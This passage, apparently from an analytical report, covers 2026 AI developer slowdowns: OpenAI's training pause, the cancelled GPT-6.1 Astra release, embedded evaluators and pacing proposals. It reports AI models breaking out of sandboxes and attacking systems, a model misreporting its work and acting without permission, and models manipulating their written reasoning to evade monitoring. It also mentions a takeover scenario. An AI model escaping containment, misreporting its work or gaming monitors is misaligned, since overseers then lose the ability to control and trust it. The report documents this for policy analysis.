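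On 6 October Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. By November it was charging $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. Anthropic still offers its Mythos models only to vetted users despite rivals' progress, but Moonshot's open-weight model has made that restriction less useful against attackers.

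Glasswing's first 50 or so members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. According to Digital Today, Amodei said Mythos had found nearly 300 in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of its usual attack testing in under three weeks.

Public records also show a surge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from spending, since Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of use and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

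Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. Anthropic confirmed that maintainers had fixed its three showcase flaws, but it didn't say how many of the 10,000 had been fixed. It said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. To fix all 10,000 between early June and early November, when Moonshot was about to publish its weights, the members would have needed to fix about 2,000 a month, even if they found no more.

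Access also fell short of the need. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time. Many of those 200 maintain software that millions of others use, so their fixes reach far more users than those organisations alone, but a hospital or small company still has to install them.

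Drawing on the episode, Amodei proposed in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments require outside tests of the most powerful models and have the power to block dangerous ones. Such a rule could keep a domestic rival from ending the defenders' head start. It would be less effective against a foreign developer that publishes its weights, unless that developer's government adopted a similar rule.

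How much a head start of seven or eight months helped defenders depends on whether software flaws run out. Stamos told Platformer that in the optimistic case, AI is one step past human ability and faces a huge but finite pool of flaws that people can fix. In the pessimistic case, each new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, so defenders need a new head start every time. Curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, offers some support for the optimistic case. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it.

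## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up sales, but its researchers can keep building the next one. Pausing training is riskier because rivals can use the time to overtake it. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that, according to experts, the workers behind the July petition wanted government help because no single company "can credibly slow down on its own".

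Three weeks later OpenAI announced its own slowdown. It cited its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July and early signs that its next major model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

### One pause or several?

Most of the training OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Press reports differ on whether the slowdown came in August or September, partly because OpenAI stopped different work at different times. The dates below come from what OpenAI published on 18 August and its follow-up on 1 September.

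| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running its best models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in | Partly "fairly quickly", then task by task |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | After the break-in, by 4 August at the latest | Two weeks later |
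| Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | Around 7 August | Gradually, with a "significant number" of tasks still paused on 18 August |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for a future version of Astra | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Not stated | Still on hold on 1 September |

Several pauses overlapped, nearly all of them in late July and August. Mowshowitz counts three, leaving out the first and last rows. OpenAI's decision in late September to cancel the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra was separate, because it didn't pause training.

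The hold on the largest run mattered most for competition, since it delayed a future model. OpenAI said it had held such runs back for longer than the two weeks, but did not say exactly how long. The hold probably lasted no more than about six weeks, because OpenAI imposed it after the July break-in. On 20 August, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) called the halt indefinite and quoted Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted the run eight days later.

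### What continued, and where the resources went

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, and kept preparing Astra for release. It didn't say it had stopped any pretraining. Altman wrote that he still expected "to ship great new models soon" and that the slowdown affected "further-out releases".

Research as a whole may even have sped up. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026). Many of those experiments were probably small, and some may have been safety tests, but OpenAI wouldn't have set that record if it had stopped most of its research.

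The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* reports that Altman told TIME OpenAI had moved significant computing power and a significant number of researchers to monitoring and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended). OpenAI gave no headcount. Its engineers also rebuilt research systems to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and moved safety work onto the new systems first.

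OpenAI says the automated systems that now monitor its strongest models use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check. Over a year, this could take more computing power than the pause did. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so if the monitoring covers more than a fifth of OpenAI's computing, it will use more in a year than the company would have lost by halting everything for two weeks. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for training.

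### Did OpenAI lose ground?

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no cost figures or revised schedules. Altman said getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that in September he again acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have a cost and said it would be worth it.

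OpenAI's commercial problems began months before its pause of a few weeks, so the pause can't explain them. Bisnow's *OpenAI's Slowing Growth Triggers Wall Street Data Center Jitters* relays an April report that OpenAI had missed its targets for revenue and new users, which insiders blamed on competition from Google and Anthropic. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) quotes Altman admitting in August that "we fell behind where we wanted to be" on pretraining. The Wall Street Journal reported on the day OpenAI announced the slowdown that the company had given investors a gloomier profit outlook, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability*.

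OpenAI's position looked better afterwards. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited group of organisations, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. On 8 September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

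Customers don't seem to have left either. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A delay might also have cost little in sales, because a company that lacks the computing power to serve all its customers couldn't have sold much more by launching earlier.

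There is no public sign that OpenAI lost customers, revenue or its place on benchmarks because of the pause. But the largest training run it held back was for a later model, so any loss would appear months afterwards, and outsiders have no earlier schedule to compare with the actual one.

The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, among others.

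### What rivals did

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI said it was slowing Astra, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. In June it had argued that a pause would have to be industry-wide and international so that no developer could overtake the others. In August, however, it defended its decision to continue by pointing to its safeguards rather than the danger of falling behind. Mowshowitz notes that the same risk report describes how Anthropic had to rewind the training of a Mythos model after a serious alignment mistake.

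Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system during a test, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). None of Meta, Google or xAI is known to have paused training in response to OpenAI's pause, though a developer could pause without announcing it.

Rivals continued to launch products through the autumn. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to more security professionals on 6 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, and Google had introduced Gemini 4 Carbon by early November. Frontier models take months to build, so these companies had probably begun work on theirs before August. The launches are therefore weak evidence that anyone sped up because OpenAI had slowed.

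Rivals also had little time to react. They had some warning: OpenAI staff told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August. But OpenAI didn't announce the two-week training pause until it was over. It revealed the hold on its largest run on 18 August and restarted that run ten days later. A competitor could hardly have bought chips, hired researchers and begun an extra training run in those ten days.

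Mowshowitz worried more about what might happen at a company such as SpaceX, which owns xAI and, he wrote, had no safety team. He thought it fortunate that the less careful developers had so far also been less capable. As long as that remains true, a short pause by OpenAI is unlikely to put the developer people fear most in the lead.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September, nine days after the large run restarted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out his view of the race in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but added that "broader interventions are required".

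Pachocki argued that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so they have to watch what models do. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He warned that this method is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without it. He concluded that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

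He also said the best argument for continuing quickly was that defenders will need powerful AI to protect people from other AI. He accepted that need but rejected it as "an excuse for recklessness".

In the essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on AI that improves itself because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He immediately added that he didn't think greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice. As in the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI is pursuing research that he would rather developers slowed together, because he expects the company to fall behind otherwise.

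But he also wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until developers had a shared set of safety standards. This prediction about rivals is more optimistic, but it has no deadline. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in November, supports it but is only one case.

The promise to withhold scaling is unilateral, but the words "as needed" let OpenAI decide when it applies. Pachocki himself called for something firmer, namely mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

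*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes two objections to appeals to slow AI development. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

### GPT-6.1 Astra

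On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a more definite commercial opportunity. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, according to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

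Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

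OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited about a month longer for an upgrade. At the weekly loss of about 5% that Zhang and colleagues estimated, GPT-6 Astra would have lost nearly a fifth of its share in that month among software developers who can easily switch.

This is better evidence of restraint than the training pause, because OpenAI gave up a particular product shortly before its launch while rivals carried on. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since customers don't want to pay for a model that misreports its work, but it could have launched the model with a warning instead of waiting.

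### Could OpenAI afford to slow down alone?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other developers. She argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, a short pause can succeed if the safety work is finished. OpenAI reported that in tests modelled on the July break-in, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

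Mowshowitz thought the pauses were a substantial step and "not cheap talk", but he said a sceptic could reasonably expect them to amount to little more than what OpenAI would have had to do anyway. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that such restraint would survive commercial pressure.

The evidence supports a modest version of the optimistic view, that a large developer can stop part of its training for a few weeks, and later cancel a release, without any visible loss of position. Many people in the industry had assumed less was possible.

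The pause doesn't refute the claim that no company can slow down alone, because OpenAI never stopped for long enough to risk its position. If the leading companies are a few months apart, a serious test would be a pause that long that also covered pretraining. The claim was also that no company can slow down *credibly*, and OpenAI didn't announce any outside verification of the pause, so its rivals had to take its word for it.

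OpenAI also had strong reasons to pause whatever its rivals did. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the company "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest", since nobody wants to train models that keep breaking out and exposing the company to lawsuits. Those dangers work like the fine in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's behaviour in August is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a pause mainly protected other people and lost the company its lead.

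## The slowdown pledges of July to November 2026

OpenAI's pause in August mainly protected OpenAI. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said in January 2026 that they would welcome a slowdown for everyone's sake if others joined.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei, who shared a stage with him that week, also said he would prefer slower progress, but he thought China was the obstacle because nobody could enforce an agreement with it. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

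Such remarks don't show which game the companies are playing. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company that would wait if its rivals did has good reason to say so. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that intends to rush has reason to say the same thing, because it gets a payoff of 5 if the others believe it and wait. Hassabis also risked little, since his condition covered every company and country and was unlikely to be met.

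### What 1,171 employees asked for

The July petition that Axios and Nolan described has 1,171 signatories according to its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), though press counts range from 1,134 to more than 1,200. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. They didn't call for anyone to slow down yet, and they made no promises for their employers.

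The statement has only one sentence about acting alone, which describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Some signatories put it more strongly in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A few weeks later, OpenAI stopped some of its training.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave the best reason for signing such a mild text. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before July, a research chief at one company may have wanted a way to slow down without knowing that his counterparts elsewhere wanted one too. In the stag hunt, learning that they do raises p, the probability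 that the rival will wait. The text can't raise p very far, because an employee gives up little by supporting the development of a tool, and that support doesn't commit the company to using it.

### Nine hours on 12 September

In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other labs. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) made the most detailed proposal yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

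He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He wanted every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

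Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that researchers can learn more from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on alignment. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, without halting training.

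His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside experts who check its safety work from inside with access close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

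Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on other people. The first step doesn't slow anything down, though it could make it possible to check later promises to slow down.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, replied an hour later, Altman at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

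| Leader | Endorsement | Offer that depends on others | Commitment for his own company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Wrote the proposal | Common standards and limits on pace | Embedded evaluators |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | None | None |
| Altman | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Told staff that month that OpenAI was open to slowing alongside others | The same evaluators, with no date |
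| Hassabis | Called the direction correct but said the details "need working through" | None that day, though he had backed a universal pause in January | None |

None of the four promised that day to train or release a particular model later than planned. Altman told Fortune, in an interview released the same day, that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That may ease investor pressure on OpenAI, but it isn't a slowdown.

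Within three hours Altman had promised to copy the evaluators. Much of the pressure that weekend came from politicians, not from recruits or customers, so his promise is weaker evidence for Anthropic's predicted "race to the top" than it looks. Berkowitz points out that the midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Endorsing a moderate plan may have looked like the best way to avoid a harsh one.

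Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different suspicion, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A joint slowdown helps whoever is ahead. If the leader is three months in front and everyone halves their speed, the runner-up needs six months to reach the point where the leader is now. This gives Amodei a selfish motive, but it makes Musk's endorsement harder to explain, since his company was behind. Musk also gave up nothing by endorsing the plan, because he made no promises.

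### Did OpenAI match the evaluators?

Altman's promise is the clearest case of one developer matching another, because both sides named the same measure. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Johnson reports that by the end of November Anthropic had brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR had already interviewed staff and studied internal data for its partly redacted November report.

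OpenAI took nine weeks. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
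- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will be on site for six weeks.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These are serious projects by capable groups, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a training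 run is unlikely to speak openly on those terms.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's publication rights. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may at least tell readers so, which has some value.

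OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. These points are reasonable for a first attempt, but Anthropic had faced the same lack of standards, and Altman had promised employee-like access without calling it a distant goal. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

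OpenAI therefore carried out part of its promise. Unlike in August, it has outsiders on site who will publish reports, but they don't have the same access as employees.

Google and SpaceX had made no such promise, and neither is known to have admitted embedded evaluators since. Both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. None of those deadlines limits how fast a company may train or release models.

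The accord comes closer than any of the September statements to solving the problem in the stag hunt, because six competitors take on similar duties at the same time and none has to go first. But it also gives every signatory a respectable minimum to fall back on, which may have weakened OpenAI's individual promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He suspects the company of retreating from the stronger promise to the weaker one.

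### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking US antitrust law. The law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the most serious offences, because the aim is usually to raise prices. A court could see a pact to delay new models in much the same way, even if the motive was good. Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors can discuss safety without creating a legal risk. Governments would need to permit the talks but wouldn't have to take part in them.

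Constantin points out that nobody in Brussels could grant an equivalent of the US waiver. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and the only informal protection it has since written for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards. A US waiver wouldn't stop European regulators from objecting to an agreement that affected customers in Europe.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. There is good reason to be wary, because companies that may legally discuss the pace of development could also discuss prices, or agree on standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. Having an official in the room and publishing a record would reduce that danger, which would largely remain if governments did no more than permit the talks, as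 Amodei suggests they need to.

Antitrust law explains only part of the companies' behaviour. It is an obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan, but it doesn't prevent a company from deciding alone to delay its own model, admit evaluators or publish what it has done. One honest reason for the companies to ask for regulation is that a government order for everyone to wait would remove the antitrust problem, since they would need no agreement among themselves.

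### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A developer that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and it can't learn this from release dates. A company could stop launching products for six months and meanwhile train its strongest model in-house. Evaluators with enough access to the training would notice. They also need to know what to measure, and the companies and their critics disagree about that.

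One option is to cap the computing power that developers spend on AI research. Another is to block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold until its developer has matching safeguards. Amodei wrote in his November essay that he was open to both but preferred the second, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) prefers caps. Inspectors can count chips, but deciding whether safeguards are good enough takes judgement, and Lifland thinks disputes over this are unavoidable in the current state of the science. However, a cap becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same chips. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks such gains account for a very large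 part of the recent acceleration.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a third measure in late November, a language model's log-perplexity. This is the average of −ln(q) over a text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to a typical q of about 50%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they have reached a specific safety goal, such as a replacement for monitoring models' written reasoning.

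In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score on each token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, and −ln(q) adds up to 700 over the page for each. If the first model splits the page into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the second splits it into 1,250, its log-perplexity is 0.56, and it seems to have passed the limit long ago. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score, but developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

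That problem is solvable, and OpenAI published its own scores to start the discussion. Pachocki admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged shared safety measures to be more urgent. In August, by contrast, rivals had to rely on OpenAI's own statements for most of what it had paused.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The belief that Chinese developers would not slow down affects almost every version of the plan. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, was among those who argued on 12 September that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agreed, warning in a passage Berkowitz quotes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

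That limit is tight. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead disappears after L/(1 − s) months. With a 12-month lead and half speed, it lasts 24 months, in which the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress and so gain 12 months for safety work. At three quarters of normal speed, the lead lasts 48 months, but the gain is still 12 months. The Americans can gain at most L months before losing the lead, however gently they slow down.

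Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but by his own estimate of the American lead, slowing down without China could gain 6 to 12 months at most. To gain more, he would need a longer lead or an agreement. He supports tighter export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and therefore probably international coordination too.

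The formula also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers mostly copy American methods some months later, they will slow down too when there is less to copy, and the lead will last longer. The same uncertainty made it impossible to say how a later GPT-4 launch would have affected Google. The record of 2026 doesn't show whether Chinese developers are mostly followers. Moonshot roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview seven to eight months after Anthropic announced it, which would be expected from either a follower with a steady lag or an independent competitor that happened to be that far behind.

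There is little direct evidence of Chinese intentions. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart, and Moonshot released a stronger model in October. But Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps show some willingness to cooperate on safety, but none of them is a promise to slow down.

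American developers have predicted that Chinese developers won't slow down, but nobody has tested this with an offer. American developers haven't slowed much themselves, so Chinese developers have had little restraint to copy or exploit. Lifland proposes that the United States test the prediction by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to show that it is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The test would use up part of the American lead. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

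### Sacks's challenge and Google's launches

Late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that their talk was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to obtain rules that suit the companies) or an election-season trick. The dare was a fair test of whether the companies meant what they said, although Sacks thought slowing down was unwise and had spent the day warning that it helps adversaries.

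Google does worst on this measure. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. The series therefore began about three weeks after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan. In late October, one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking while only selected users had access to it. It scored nine points more than the previous Gemini.

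The launches don't show that Google broke its word, because Hassabis hadn't promised to delay anything and Google probably began training these models before September. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in the autumn, but both have announced delays, and Google is not known to have announced any.

### OpenAI's proposals of 30 November

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

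Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to companies that didn't. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which at least gives evaluators something to examine.

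They argued for shared rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI reported that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure for that cost. The essay commits OpenAI to very little before others agree, because the limits have not yet been set.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

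Anthropic published a more definite plan the same day. In his second essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

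Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough, and had restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

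The waiting period addresses the danger that Amodei had put first in September. If each model helps build the next, progress can accelerate and leave little time to examine the models doing the work. The wait sets a minimum length for each round of development. Amodei wants a law that starts the period at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend it.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland's two milestones are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research and development, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

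| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement in a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Like Lifland's other figures, this is the median of a very wide range, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

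The postponement gains so little time because Anthropic's staff and models can spend the six weeks improving methods that the eventual training run will use. A waiting period holds back the models that speed up the research. It also applies again to each new model, which is probably why the second milestone slips by more than the first. But Anthropic has called its wait an experiment and hasn't promised to keep it for the whole period. If Anthropic waits and its rivals don't, the delay to the first such system anywhere could be much smaller than the delay in the table.

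Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading US companies are so close together. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of two or three days. If the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, it has little effect on the company's lead, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a serious loss. Anthropic could still lose sales, because products based on the new model may arrive up to six weeks late. The extra safety staff may also matter more than the dates, since 100 people can do a good deal of work in six weeks that Lifland's estimate of capabilities doesn't include.

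Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that their price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's movement can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence against a chief executive's fear that shareholders would punish any delay.

The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected from Anthropic's share-sale documents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the plan but objects to the strategy behind it. Anthropic tries to stay at the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He believes those practices are inadequate, and if he is right, the benefit of rivals copying them does not make up for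 the harm of encouraging the race.

In the second essay, Amodei described how he thinks the copying works. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

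No rival is known to have matched the training delay or the 14-day wait by 5 December, but five days is too short to judge. Rivals also learned of the delay only after it had begun, so they couldn't respond during its first weeks. Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone the training run again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. A second postponement, after rivals have had time to respond, would be a harder test of whether Anthropic will wait when others don't.

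## Models and experiments on how competitors respond to each other

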